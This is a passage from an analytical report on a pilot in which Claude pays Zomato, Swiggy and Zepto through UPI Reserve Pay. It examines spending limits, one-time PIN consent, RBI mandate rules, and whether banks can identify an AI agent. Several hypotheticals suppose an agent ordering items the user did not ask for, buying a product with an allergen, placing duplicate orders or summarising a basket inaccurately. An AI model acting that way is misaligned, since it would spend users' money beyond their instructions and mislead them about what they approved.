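The AutoPay threshold would give less protection than any column in the table. An agent could spend up to Rs 15,000 in one payment without a PIN, or Rs 45,000 by making one such payment to each of three merchants. Twenty payments at the threshold would total Rs 3 lakh, compared with Rs 12,000 for twenty orders of Rs 600. The 24-hour notice should prevent an agent from making twenty unannounced payments in an hour. Otherwise, since there would be no reserve to run out or renew, only the terms of each mandate and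 the money in the account would limit the total.

If the pilot uses Reserve Pay and UPI Circle together, the stricter limit would presumably apply in each case. One merchant could then take at most Rs 10,000 from a reserve, one order could cost at most Rs 5,000, and three merchants together could take at most Rs 15,000 in a month. This would be the safest of the possible arrangements for the user.

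### Which kinds of limit Reserve Pay has

How well a spending cap protects a user depends on what it applies to. A cap of Rs 10,000 per payment would allow an agent to spend Rs 2 lakh in twenty orders, while a cap of Rs 10,000 per merchant would allow far less. Reserve Pay has a firm limit per merchant, but other kinds of limit are missing or incomplete.

| What the limit applies to | Reserve Pay | UPI Circle for devices and software |
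| --- | --- | --- |
| Each payment | No separate limit; one debit can take all that remains | Rs 5,000 |
| Each merchant | Rs 10,000 in one reserve | No separate limit |
| Each period | Expiry after at most 90 days; only Cashfree mentions a monthly limit | Rs 15,000 a month, and Rs 5,000 in the first 24 hours |
| Each agent | None | Rs 15,000 a month for each device or profile |

The merchant can use the reserve for 90 days before it expires, but an agent could spend the full Rs 10,000 in the first hour. The bank would have to enforce a daily, weekly or monthly maximum on debits to spread the money over the three months, and Razorpay's published limits don't include one.

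There is no limit per agent because each reserve belongs to a user and a merchant, with no separate share for Claude. NPCI requires merchants to let users make Reserve Pay the default payment method in the merchant's app, and OC 228 reportedly allows only one reserve per merchant. Orders placed by Claude, by another AI assistant or by the user in the app would therefore probably all draw on the same money. If a user with a Rs 10,000 reserve for Zomato spent Rs 7,000 through its app, only Rs 3,000 would be left for orders by Claude.

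Because agents share the reserve, their total spending at a merchant can't exceed Rs 10,000. This is less helpful to a user who wants to limit one agent's spending across merchants. To limit Claude to Rs 5,000 in all, the user would have to divide that sum among merchants in advance, for example by reserving Rs 2,000 each for Zomato and Swiggy and Rs 1,000 for Zepto. A Rs 1,500 order from Zepto would then fail even if Claude had spent nothing elsewhere. The user would also need a bank that allowed three reserves at once.

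### Choosing a lower limit

Users can reserve less than the maximum, and the bank enforces whatever lower sum they approve. NPCI requires the page where users change a reserve to state the limits on the amount and end date, so users should be able to compare their choices with those limits.

A lower limit greatly reduces the loss in the worst cases. Suppose an agent with a reserve of Rs 2,000, the sum in Razorpay's grocery example, tried to place twenty orders of Rs 600. The first three would go through, for a total of Rs 1,800, and the bank would refuse the rest. With the maximum reserve of Rs 10,000, sixteen would go through, for a total of Rs 9,600. Three reserves of Rs 2,000 at different merchants would expose Rs 6,000, compared with Rs 30,000 for three at the maximum.

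Smaller reserves require more frequent approvals. A household that spends Rs 8,000 a month at one online grocer could cover the month with a single reserve, or with four reserves of Rs 2,000, entering the PIN each time. The smaller reserves would also give it four chances to check what the agent had bought. But an order for Rs 2,300 would fail unless the user first raised the limit, so the largest order the user normally expects is a sensible starting point.

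Merchants have reasons to prefer that users reserve a larger sum. Razorpay advertises guaranteed collection as a benefit for businesses, and NPCI recommends that merchants promote Reserve Pay on their home pages and just before the payment page. The merchant's software also proposes the sum, and Razorpay has not published what Zomato, Swiggy or Zepto suggests in the Claude pilot. If the screen showed the system's ceiling of Rs 10,000 already filled in, many people would probably accept it.

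Proposed Reserve Bank rules might give users finer control. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reported on 23 November that the draft rules would require banks to let customers set a maximum per transaction, per beneficiary and per day for each digital payment channel, as well as a daily maximum across all channels. The Reserve Bank is taking comments until 14 December. For an agent, a limit per transaction would fill the largest gap in Reserve Pay. If a user set it at Rs 1,000 and Claude ordered a dinner for Rs 1,400, the bank would refuse the debit even if the reserve held enough to cover it.

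The limits might not cover Reserve Pay, because the merchant starts each debit under an earlier approval, and the draft's power to disable a channel applies to debits that customers start themselves. A limit of Rs 1,000 on every UPI payment would also make it hard to pay rent. A limit for one beneficiary would be more practical, but it would largely duplicate the reserve unless the customer could set it for each payment.

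NPCI's planned Unified Agent Protocol could change the ceiling and the kinds of limit. According to Business Standard, a payment system for agents has to establish the limits of an agent's authority as well as its identity. Apetrei reports that NPCI's design would let customers set rules for when and how much an agent may pay, and that reserves used by agents might have a different maximum and validity period. If NPCI raised the ceiling without adding a per-payment limit, the largest single order an agent could place would rise by the same amount.

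## One PIN for many payments: what the user approves and what the rules require

A user enters the UPI PIN once to approve a reserve, and the issuing bank asks for no further proof for up to 90 days. The PIN both authenticates the user (shows who they are) and authorises payment (records their agreement to it).

The Reserve Bank's main rules on the subject, the *Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025*, define authentication as validating and confirming the credentials of the customer who originates a payment instruction, but they don't define authorisation. The difference between the two hardly matters in an ordinary UPI purchase, because the screen shows the payee and the amount when the customer types the PIN.

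A user can pass authentication without understanding what they have agreed to, for example when a fraudster tricks them into entering a PIN. A Reserve Bank discussion paper, quoted in Khaitan & Co's commentary on the 2026 rules for standing payments, observed that typical digital payment fraud works mostly by manipulating users and may involve no technical break-in. Conversely, a user who replies "yes, order it" in a chat with Claude has agreed to a purchase but has given the bank no credential to check.

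With Reserve Pay, the bank authenticates the user once, and the user authorises a class of later payments, even if none of them exists yet.

### What the approval settles

| Term | Settled by the PIN? | Who or what settles it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee | Yes, one merchant | |
| Account or credit line | Yes, the user picks it in the UPI app | |
| Maximum total | Yes | |
| End date | Yes | |
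| Goods | No | The user and Claude, in the chat |
| Price of each order | No | The merchant's prices and the choice of goods |
| Time of each order | No | Whoever places the order |
| Number of orders | No | Only the balance and the end date limit it |

NPCI lets users set up a reserve during a purchase or separately, and prescribes the same screens for both. Users approve an amount and a date either way, but at checkout they have at least one order to judge these by, while on the settings page of a merchant's app they have none.

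In another request from Razorpay's release, a user asks Claude to order a Diet Coke and their favourite Lay's chips from Zepto before a World Cup match starts. The merchant, Zepto, is the only one of these details that the reserve fixes, so the bank would still pay if the wrong chips arrived after the match.

In UPI Circle, the feature for delegating payments, the user approves the device or software that may pay, without specifying a merchant. According to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), the UPI app must display that device or software before the user links it, and the user must consent with two factors. In Reserve Pay, the user instead approves payments to a named merchant, and the approval doesn't specify who may place the orders.

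### The two-factor rule and its exemptions

India already required two factors for digital payments before the Reserve Bank issued the 2025 Directions on 25 September of that year. The Directions restate the rule in general terms, and banks and payment companies had to comply by 1 April 2026, about six weeks after the Claude pilot became public. The Reserve Bank set three conditions for domestic payments:

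- The customer must prove their identity with at least two distinct factors, drawn from something they have, something they know or something they are. A software token, a PIN and a fingerprint are examples.
- Unless the customer is using a physical card at the point of sale, at least one factor must be dynamic, which means that the proof is unique to that transaction.
- The factors must be independent enough that a thief who obtains one does not weaken the other.

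Setting up a reserve seems to meet these conditions, since the user approves it with a PIN on their own registered phone. It is harder to see how a debit four days later meets them. The customer supplies nothing at that point, and the merchant's token is not the customer's credential. If each debit counts as a separate transaction, it has no authentication factor from the customer, let alone one unique to that transaction.

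The Directions allow exemptions and list six that were in force at the time of issue. These cover small contactless card payments, recurring payments after the first, certain prepaid instruments such as gift cards, electronic road tolls, small offline payments, and travel bookings on corporate cards. Reserve Pay is not on the list, either by that name or as "single block, multiple debits". Only the exemption for recurring payments could plausibly cover it.

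The answer matters to banks because they must compensate the customer in full for losses from payments that break the Directions.

### What the rules for recurring payments demand

The recurring-payment exemption depends on a separate set of rules. On 21 April 2026 the Reserve Bank issued its *Digital Payments – E-mandate Framework, 2026*, which took effect at once and replaced eight circulars from 2019 to 2024. An e-mandate is a mandate that the customer gives electronically, and the Framework applies to recurring payments by card, UPI or prepaid instruments such as wallets. Its main duties are these:

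- **Registration.** The bank may register the mandate only after checking a second factor, and the mandate must have an end date. Where the amount varies, the bank must let the customer set a maximum for any single payment.
- **First payment.** This needs a second factor too. One check can cover both steps if the payment goes through together with the registration.
- **Advance notice.** At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank must tell the customer the merchant, the amount, the date and time, and the reason. The customer can then opt out of that payment or of the whole mandate.
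- **Notice afterwards.** The bank must report the completed payment and explain how to complain.
- **Threshold.** The Rs 15,000 threshold for a second factor stays, as do the exceptions with a limit of Rs 1 lakh.

The threshold was much lower when the Reserve Bank first allowed such payments on cards. In *Processing of e-mandate on cards for recurring transactions* (2019), the bank set the maximum at Rs 2,000 and described the advance notice as both a way to reduce risk and a convenience for customers.

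Banks no longer check that the customer is present for a payment below the threshold. In its circular on the Rs 1 lakh limit, NPCI told banks to process smaller debits using only a digital signature, a cryptographic code that shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it. The signature can confirm that a mandate is genuine without showing whether the customer wants today's payment.

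The advance notice partly makes up for this by giving the customer the amount and date, which a variable mandate leaves open, and a day to refuse. An AutoPay customer therefore agrees to a type of payment when registering and can later refuse any individual payment.

### Whether a Reserve Pay debit is a recurring payment

The Framework does not define "recurring" or mention Reserve Pay. If the word requires a regular schedule, buying samosas on a Tuesday and groceries the following Sunday doesn't qualify. But the Reserve Bank has used the word more loosely. In *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions* (2024), it extended the e-mandate rules to automatic top-ups of FASTag, the electronic toll tag on Indian cars, and the National Common Mobility Card, which people use on public transport. It described these payments as recurring "but without any fixed periodicity" and therefore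 exempted them from advance notice.

Automatic toll tag top-ups are the closest precedent for Reserve Pay. Debits from a reserve also go repeatedly to one payee at irregular times, under a limit that the customer chose. Razorpay files its integration guide for the feature under recurring payments. The comparison is imperfect because Claude's orders don't follow a rule like the toll tag's, which triggers a top-up when the balance falls below a level that the customer set. Under that rule, the customer has chosen the trigger and knows what the money buys.

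The Reserve Bank also appears to treat Reserve Pay as distinct from recurring mandates. Its *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2022), which announced the feature, listed recurring mandates and single blocks of funds as existing functions of UPI and multiple debits from one block as a new one. It said that separate instructions would be issued to NPCI. The titles in NPCI's list of circulars make a similar distinction, placing FASTag top-ups under "UPI AutoPay" and single block, multiple debits under "UPI Mandate".

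The payment companies mostly follow this second view. Pine Labs calls Reserve Pay an extension of the one-time mandate, and Cashfree likewise describes a one-time mandate with multiple debits added. Pine Labs says that no advance notice is necessary because the funds are already blocked, but it cites no rule for this. Setu's *Reserve (One Time Mandates)* gives a fuller reason: a customer who allows the block has in effect consented to the transaction. However, Setu was writing about a block that pays for one thing and ends after one debit.

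Each way of classifying the debits solves one legal problem and leaves another:

| How the law might treat a debit | PIN for each debit? | 24 hours' notice? | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a recurring payment | No, after the first | Yes | The Framework excuses only FASTag and mobility card top-ups from notice |
| As part of the block that the user already approved | No | No | Neither the Directions nor the Framework says this |
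| As a new payment | Yes | No | Reserve Pay would lose its main purpose |

In practice, Reserve Pay has the PIN exemption of a recurring payment and the notice exemption of a one-time mandate, but the same debits can't consistently be treated as both. The bank should give a day's notice if the debits are recurring, and the PIN exemption does not apply if they aren't.

Under the recurring reading, the first debit could also require a second PIN entry. In its circular on the Rs 1 lakh limit, NPCI waived the second factor for a first payment only if it came within five minutes of the mandate's creation. If banks applied the same test to Reserve Pay, a user who set up a reserve on Monday and first ordered through Claude on Wednesday would have to enter the PIN again.

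Treating the block as the transaction and the debits as its execution best fits the way companies run Reserve Pay. The bank would then have authenticated the transaction when the user approved the block, and the PIN would not need to be unique to each order. Reserve Pay would also need no exemption, which would explain why it is missing from the list. But a block only holds money in the user's account, while each debit transfers some of it to the merchant for goods the user may not have thought of when approving the block.

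Neither of the Reserve Bank's two texts provides a legal basis for debits with no PIN and no notice. There may be one in the separate instructions the Reserve Bank promised NPCI, or in NPCI's circulars on the feature, OC 200 and OC 228. NPCI has to follow the Directions too, so a waiver would presumably need to come from the Reserve Bank. This doesn't make the pilot unlawful. The Reserve Bank created the feature and wanted merchants to be able to debit the money "whenever needed", so it is unlikely to object to the basic design.

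The classification still matters to users because, under the Framework, a customer could insist on a maximum for each payment, which Reserve Pay lacks, and could veto an order during the notice period. But the Framework also exempts e-mandate payments from any other limits the customer has set. If a shopper capped all UPI payments at Rs 1,000 under the rules that the Reserve Bank proposed in November 2026, the cap might not apply to Claude's orders.

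A person familiar with NPCI's plans for agents told Business Standard that much of the current regulation was written with human users in mind, and that the industry needs enforceable guidelines for a "new member" that starts and authorises payments.

### The case for consent given once

Announcing the pilot, Rajola said that users can "give consent once" and let intelligent systems transact for them in a controlled, transparent way. She didn't set out an argument, but one can reconstruct it from the design of Reserve Pay:

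1. People can agree in advance to a class of payments without knowing the details of each one.
2. The account holder gave this agreement, because the bank checked their PIN.
3. They understood the terms, including that later payments would need no PIN.
4. Every later debit falls within those terms.
5. They can see the debits and withdraw their agreement at any time.
6. Therefore they have consented to every debit.

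The law already accepts premise 1, since AutoPay depends on it. But the Framework sets conditions, including the notice and the veto, so it gives only limited support to an arrangement that lacks them. Premise 2 is the best supported, because the bank tests it directly.

Premise 3 depends on what the user sees and understands. NPCI requires help text on the setup page that explains how Reserve Pay works, but people have misread similar approvals. Angel One's *NPCI Plans to Tighten Rules on UPI Collect and Autopay* attributed some complaints about UPI to approvals that did not clearly distinguish a one-time payment from a standing mandate. The report concerned older features, but a user placing a first order could make the same mistake with a reserve and think the PIN approved only the payment for that order.

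The bank can guarantee premise 4 for the merchant, the sum and the date, but the terms don't include the user's instructions to Claude.

Premise 5 is weaker than it sounds, because the notification arrives after the money has gone and companies disagree about where a user can cancel a reserve. Problems with AutoPay also give some reason for caution. Three days after the pilot's formal launch, Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026), citing the newspaper Mint, reported that the Reserve Bank had asked NPCI to examine a rise in wrong deductions and users' difficulties with cancelling mandates.

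### Consent to a limit and consent to a purchase

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion claims too much. A person who approves a Rs 5,000 reserve for a grocer has agreed that the grocer may collect up to that amount. Most people would take this to mean payment for things they order. They haven't agreed to buy whatever an agent selects until the money is gone.

Seth raises the case of an agent that buys a cheaper product than the one the user normally chooses. The merchant is right, the amount is within the limit, and the user has saved money. The purchase could still be wrong, for instance if the usual brand was the only one without an ingredient the user is allergic to. The user's approval of the reserve doesn't show whether they agreed to this purchase. That depends on what they told the agent and what discretion they meant to give it.

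In a speech that IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reported on 7 December, the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, Swaminathan J., asked whether a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse their monthly spending has also authorised it to make a purchase or move funds. He said that institutions must be able to establish what an agent is authorised to do and enforce those limits. A reserve limits what the merchant can collect, so it restricts the agent only indirectly.

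A defender of the pilot could accept all this and argue that the reserve was never meant to be the user's only consent. In Razorpay's samosa example, the user also confirms the order in the chat. On this view, the user approves a way of paying with the PIN and the purchase itself in the chat. This is a better argument than "consent once", but it relies on two acts of consent, and the bank checks only the PIN.

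### The comparison with saved payment methods

Defenders can also point to online shops, where customers save a card or load a wallet and then buy things with a tap. This works because the customer agrees to each purchase by placing the order, not by saving the card. Reserve Pay could work the same way, and it more or less does when a person uses a reserve inside Zomato's own app.

The comparison with a saved card fits India less well than countries where a saved card needs no further proof. According to the Merchant Payments Alliance, a customer must give explicit consent with a second factor even to save a card as a token, and a pre-ticked box is not enough. Buying with the saved card is a separate transaction, and the 2025 Directions contain no general exemption for it. They also repealed a 2016 relaxation for online card payments of up to Rs 2,000. Wallets have had similar rules. According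 to an older summary in the National Law Review, every wallet payment needed a second factor, except small recurring ones. NPCI itself promotes Reserve Pay as a way to avoid "the hassle of multiple OTPs", which suggests that Indian shoppers could not already skip them.

A more basic difference is that a saved card only spares the customer from re-entering payment details. The customer still picks the goods, looks at the total and presses the button, whereas an agent can do all three. The comparison therefore shows that people can safely authenticate less often, provided they still authorise each purchase themselves. It supports the Claude pilot to the extent that a reply in the chat is as informed and deliberate as pressing the button.

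How much a single consent can cover also depends on what the agent is buying. *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports two predictions from a Business Standard event in October 2026. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, expected agents to catch on early for utility bills and subscription renewals, where the risk is low. Pramod Mulani of the payments company Juspay expected travel bookings to be among the earliest uses, because they involve so many decisions. A customer who approves an electricity bill in advance knows the supplier and roughly the amount, and has nothing to choose. A customer booking a flight would mostly want to approve the choices themselves. A dinner order is somewhere in between. The more Claude has to choose, the weaker the original PIN is as evidence that the user wanted the result.

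## Whether the bank can tell that an AI agent is paying

When a bank pays a Reserve Pay debit, it knows which merchant is collecting the money, but it probably can't tell whether Claude or the user placed the order. The user gave permission to the merchant, and the merchant's side starts each debit.

The sample approval link in Razorpay's integration guide has no field for an app, delegate or software that may spend the money. Claude therefore spends indirectly, by placing orders with Zomato, which may debit the user for them. Zomato decides whose orders to accept, somewhat as a shopkeeper decides who can add to a family's tab.

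### From Claude to the bank

Razorpay has described the later steps between the chat and the bank in some detail, but not the first. Its product page for agentic payments advertises more than 40 tools and programming interfaces for AI but doesn't explain how an assistant's request becomes a debit. The table shows the likely route.

| Step | What identifies whoever is acting | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
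| Claude sends the order to software run by Razorpay or the merchant | The user's account with the merchant, and the connection that Claude uses | Inferred |
| The merchant's side creates an order with Razorpay | The merchant's secret key | Razorpay's guide |
| The merchant's side requests payment | The customer's number, token, phone number and email address | Razorpay's guide |
| Razorpay sends the debit through NPCI's network | The merchant's payment address and the mandate | Inferred from the approval link |
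| The issuing bank checks the debit and pays it | The mandate and its remaining balance | Inferred from the checks that payment companies describe |

Razorpay or the merchant almost certainly knows that an order came from Claude, because it arrives through a connection built for chatbots and the result has to go back to the chat. Neither seems to pass this information on. The payment request in Razorpay's guide has ten fields, and none is for an agent, an app or a device.

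A merchant could still write "ordered by Claude" in the notes, which have room for 15 entries of up to 256 characters each. But the notes are free text, and Razorpay describes them only as a place to store extra information. It doesn't mention passing them on to NPCI or the bank. Even if Razorpay did pass them on, the bank would have only the merchant's word for who placed the order.

The approval link also contains a purpose code, which labels the type of UPI payment. The code is 77, which Juspay's *Purpose Code* lists as single block, multiple debits for online goods and services. Share trading has its own code, 76, and there are others for travel, hospitals and gifts, but none for AI agents. The bank can therefore recognise a Reserve Pay mandate for online shopping, but the code doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent is doing the shopping.

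A bank could try to guess from the pattern of payments whether an agent is paying. Twenty orders in an hour would look automated, but a single order for samosas looks the same whether Claude or a person places it. Razorpay's list of errors includes payments that fail the bank's risk checks or exceed a limit on frequency. Razorpay lists these errors for setting up a reserve, so it isn't clear that banks run the same checks on later debits.

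The guide is for merchants in general, and the pilot may use a private version with an extra field that marks agent payments, though neither NPCI nor Razorpay has mentioned one. Razorpay also promotes Reserve Pay to other merchants for ordering through AI assistants, using the same published steps, so an agent field probably wasn't left out of the guide by mistake.

### Two orders from one shop on the same day

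Suppose a user has a Rs 3,000 reserve with Zepto. At noon they order Rs 700 of vegetables by hand in Zepto's app and pay from the reserve. At six, Claude orders Rs 900 of snacks from Zepto in a chat. Both orders would probably draw on the same reserve, leaving Rs 1,400. The bank would see two debits by Zepto under one mandate, with nothing to show that a person placed the first and an AI agent the second.

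The limit of one active reserve per merchant seems to prevent Zepto from using one token for its app and another for Claude. Razorpay's guide allows a customer to have several tokens, but each token represents a separate mandate.

Zepto might get around that limit by opening a second merchant account for chat orders. Razorpay ties each token to the merchant account that created it, so the bank would have two mandates and could refuse debits under one of them. The user would need a bank that allowed two reserves, and nobody has described the pilot as working this way.

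Suppose that at seven the user sees that Claude ordered the wrong snacks and wants to stop it from buying anything else, but still wants to shop in the app. The bank can't block only Claude's purchases, because it can only act on the mandate as a whole. If Zepto cancelled the token, the remaining Rs 1,400 would go back to the user, and neither the user nor Claude could draw on the reserve again. Razorpay's documentation also mentions a "paused" state for tokens but doesn't explain how to pause one. A pause would presumably affect both of them too.

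If the user ends the reserve, Claude can no longer pay at Zepto because it doesn't have the UPI PIN. The user can still buy there by entering the PIN for each order, and loses only the faster checkout. To keep the faster checkout and stop only Claude, they would have to rely on Zepto, Razorpay or the settings in Claude to block orders from the chat.

### How UPI Circle identifies software

In UPI Circle, by contrast, the user gives permission to the software itself. The October 2025 circular that opened the feature to devices and software, as Khaitan & Co summarise it, sets out checks at three stages:

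1. Before any user can link the software, the bank that brings it onto UPI must examine it and evaluate its security.
2. When a user links it, that bank must obtain the user's consent and verify their mobile number, for instance with a one-time password. It also records identifiers for the device or the user, including the user's profile ID if the delegate is software.
3. At each payment, that bank must validate the identifiers again. The issuing bank must also check both the device ID and the user ID before it debits the account.

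The payment messages differ as well. Oracle's *UPI Circle*, a page of notes on its software for banks, describes payment requests with purpose code 87 and a role named `DELEGATE`. A separate message adds, changes or removes a delegate. Oracle's *India Unified Payment Interface (UPI) User Guide* (2026) lists separate screens for limits on fully delegated payments and ordinary UPI limits. A bank with this software can treat a delegate's payments differently from the account holder's own.

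If Claude were a delegate in the Zepto example, the bank could refuse the six o'clock order and still pay for the vegetables. The user could also remove Claude in the UPI app without changing anything else. The bank may even be able to distinguish software from a human delegate, because Juspay lists another code, BH, for payments by connected devices.

NPCI planned to give each connected device its own UPI ID, linked to the user's account, according to Business Standard's *Smart devices to be next bastion for UPI with IoT-ready payment system*. It seems to have had something similar in mind for chatbots in 2025. FF News described the payments in that October's demonstration with Gemini as coming from "user-authorized AI chatbots".

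The bank can use UPI Circle's identifiers to see which registered profile a payment came from, but not whether the AI followed its instructions. Someone who took over a user's chatbot account might well pay with valid identifiers. Some of UPI Circle's rules also suit gadgets better than chatbots. Khaitan & Co report that the two devices must be physically close when the user links them, which makes sense for a watch and a phone but is hard to apply to an AI system that runs in a data centre.

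### The Unified Agent Protocol and its postponement

NPCI's planned Unified Agent Protocol (UAP) would bring agent identity to UPI more generally. Business Standard says UAP is needed because trust in UPI was built around people and their devices. Once software can shop, a payment system also has to establish whether the agent is legitimate, whether the user has authorised it, how far that authority goes, and who is accountable if the agent exceeds it.

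The plan has a part for each of these:

- **Registration** would put agents on record before they can pay. They could come from merchants' apps, payment platforms, or AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*.
- **Verification** would check that an agent asking for a payment is genuine and is acting for that user.
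- **Limits** would come from the user's rules on when and how much the agent may pay.
- **Accountability** would rest on audit trails, which Apetrei lists among the built-in features, and on planned liability rules.

The protocol would run on the existing UPI network and is expected to build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. If it works as intended, banks, merchants and AI companies wouldn't need separate agreements to trust one another's agents. A bank that accepted agents from the common system could accept Claude's payments without dealing with Anthropic.

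Outlook Business reports that NPCI would only check whether a payment request is genuine, as it does now, and would not see what the agent is buying. If the user asked for samosas and Claude ordered pakoras within its spending limit, the request would still be valid.

NPCI has not published the design, so it isn't known what would count as one agent. The register might have one entry for Claude or a separate entry for each user's Claude. With one entry, NPCI could halt every Claude payment in the country if a fault appeared, but it would need another way to stop a single user's agent. Separate entries would make that easy, much as UPI Circle does.

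NPCI put the protocol on hold in September 2026, the evening before its planned launch at the Global Fintech Fest, because it was still waiting for the Reserve Bank's clearance. Kanchwala pointed out in *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* that NPCI still had not formally confirmed the framework at the start of that month.

Business Standard reports that the open concerns include user protection, liability for agents that "go rogue", and governance standards for a technology that is still changing. Two of its five sources expected NPCI to apply for clearance again after addressing them. One source called the work a step in the right direction because India needs its own protocol, so the delay doesn't look like a rejection of the idea. But all the sources are unnamed, and NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

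By early December 2026 there was still no public word of the Reserve Bank's clearance or a new launch date.

### Who vouches for the agent

Several other companies are working on standards for payments by agents. Under each standard, a bank or shop most needs to know who vouches for the agent, since any program can identify itself as Claude.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant for merchants. Business Standard reported that Rishi Chhabra, Visa's head in India, said at the newspaper's event in October 2026 that the protocol helps merchants verify an agent's identity and find out what it is permitted to do. Mastercard has an Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, and NPCI is developing a RuPay Agentic Protocol for its own card network. Mastercard has also made what it calls its first authenticated agentic transaction in India. Apetrei dates this to June 2026, but the company's announcement is filed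 under February.

Pine Labs launched its protocol, P3P, in June 2026. It extends UPI's existing mandates to payments that agents trigger, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). Once the user gives permission, the agent can browse, choose, negotiate and pay without asking again. The first business to use it was Gullak, which sells digital gold and lets users set an agent to buy at a target price. Pine Labs also offers P3P as a way for agents to start and manage Reserve Pay transactions, which makes it the closest of these schemes to the Claude pilot.

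| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent? | Who relies on this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve Pay in the Claude pilot | Nobody, so far as is known; the merchant decides which orders to accept | The issuing bank relies on the merchant |
| UPI Circle for software | The bank that brought the software onto UPI, together with the user who linked it | The issuing bank |
| Unified Agent Protocol (on hold) | Probably NPCI, or a register under its rules | Banks and merchants |
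| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Probably Visa | Merchants |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework | Probably Mastercard | Probably merchants |
| RuPay Agentic Protocol | Probably NPCI | Not known |
| Pine Labs' P3P | Possibly Pine Labs; its launch publicity covers the user's consent, not checks on the agent | Not known |

Visa's approach would add less to the Claude pilot than it might elsewhere. It helps a shop tell a legitimate agent from an unknown program on its website, but Zepto and Zomato receive Claude's orders through a dedicated connection, so they probably already know that an agent is ordering. The bank lacks this information. UPI Circle provides it to the bank, and the UAP presumably would too.

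Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay said at the same October event that the industry shouldn't assume a single protocol would dominate. If more than one of these schemes survives, an assistant that pays by card and by UPI might need several parties to vouch for it. Google's AP2, another protocol for agents, focuses more on proving what the user approved.

### Whether small purchases need an agent's identity

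Limiting a small reserve to one merchant may be enough protection, because only that merchant can collect the money and the loss can't exceed the reserve. If Claude makes a mistake with a Rs 2,000 reserve at Zomato, the result will probably be an unwanted food order costing at most Rs 2,000.

Shops and banks already can't always tell who is ordering. A teenager can order from Zepto on a parent's phone and spend from the same reserve without the bank knowing. Knowing that an order came from Claude also wouldn't help the bank judge whether it was the right order. With registration, small developers might struggle to get their agents approved, and banks would learn which AI assistants their customers use.

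This argument assumes that checking the merchant is enough to check the purchase. The mandate fixes who gets the money without controlling who receives the goods. If an attacker took over a user's chat and had groceries sent to another address, the payment would still go to the right shop for an allowed amount. The merchant might notice the new address, but the bank wouldn't. Identifying the agent wouldn't prevent this theft if the attacker were using the real Claude, though it would stop a program impersonating Claude and help investigators trace the order.

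Identifying the agent is more useful when it has access to several merchants. A bank that could recognise Claude's payments could cap them at a total of Rs 5,000 across Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto without limiting the user's own orders. According to Business Standard, another of Chhabra's reasons for verifying agents was to make transactions traceable from beginning to end. If nothing on the debit identifies the agent, anyone tracing a disputed order has to get the records from the merchant, Razorpay or Anthropic.

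The best reason to identify the agent in each debit is that it would help banks stop a fault that causes small losses for many users. Suppose a faulty update made Claude place every order twice. Thousands of users might each lose a few hundred rupees, and to their banks the extra debits would just look like a busy evening for food delivery. If the debits identified the agent, a bank could spot the common cause and refuse Claude's payments until Anthropic fixed the fault, while people who ordered by hand could still pay. Without that identification, banks would have to wait for the merchants or Razorpay to act, or block Reserve Pay debits for everyone at those merchants.

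The merchant limit is a reasonable substitute for identifying the agent in a closed pilot where each user has one modest reserve. It becomes a poor substitute if banks allow several reserves at once, NPCI raises the ceiling, or millions of people start using the same agent. All three could happen with a wider launch, so it makes sense to decide before then how banks will identify agents.

NPCI could take a smaller step in the meantime by creating a purpose code for orders that agents place. NPCI's *Purpose Code '01' as an identifier for One Time Mandate (OTM) block* (2021) describes a similar use, in which code 01 and a merchant category together mark the blocks that investors approve when they apply for shares in a new listing. With a code for agents, banks could count such payments, set a lower limit for them, or let customers switch them off. But the merchant's side would have to apply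 the code honestly, and the bank still wouldn't know which agent had placed the order.

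## What the user's confirmation in the chat controls

The confirmation is the user's agreement, in the chat, to an order that Claude has proposed but not yet placed. It is the pilot's only control over what Claude buys. When the user approves the reserve by PIN, they don't choose anything to buy, and the bank pays each debit without knowing what it is for.

A useful confirmation is separate from the request and comes after Claude has filled in whatever the request left open, such as the restaurant, price and delivery address, and shown the user the result.

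The reply is weaker evidence than a PIN that the user approved the payment. Anyone holding the user's unlocked phone can type "yes" in a chat, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the bank sees the reply. Unlike a PIN, a reply also needs interpreting. If the user writes "fine, but no onions" or "ok if it gets here by eight", Claude has to decide whether the user has agreed to the order as it stands.

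A UPI app shows the user the details of the actual payment request, but in a chat Claude may write the summary itself, so the user could agree to a description that doesn't match the basket.

### Razorpay's three examples

Razorpay mentions a confirmation in only one of the three examples in its February release.

| Request | What Claude does, according to Razorpay | Does Razorpay mention a confirmation? |
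| --- | --- | --- |
| Samosas and chai for the team, from a favourite restaurant on Zomato | Checks the options, shows them and places the order | Yes, one |
| Italian dinner for two under Rs 1,000, from a highly rated restaurant on Swiggy | Finds options, considers past preferences, fills the cart and places the order | No |
| A Diet Coke and favourite Lay's chips from Zepto before a match | Handles everything "from discovery to checkout" | No |

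Even the Zomato example is vague about what the user confirms. Razorpay writes that Claude presents the options and then orders "with a single confirmation". The user may be confirming a complete order, with a total and an address, or only the choice of restaurant.

The Swiggy request leaves Claude the most to decide. The user gives a cuisine, a budget and a preference for good ratings, and Claude chooses the restaurant and every dish. It isn't clear whether the Rs 1,000 budget includes the delivery fee. In the Zepto request, the user names the products but not the pack sizes, and Claude has to work out which flavour is the favourite.

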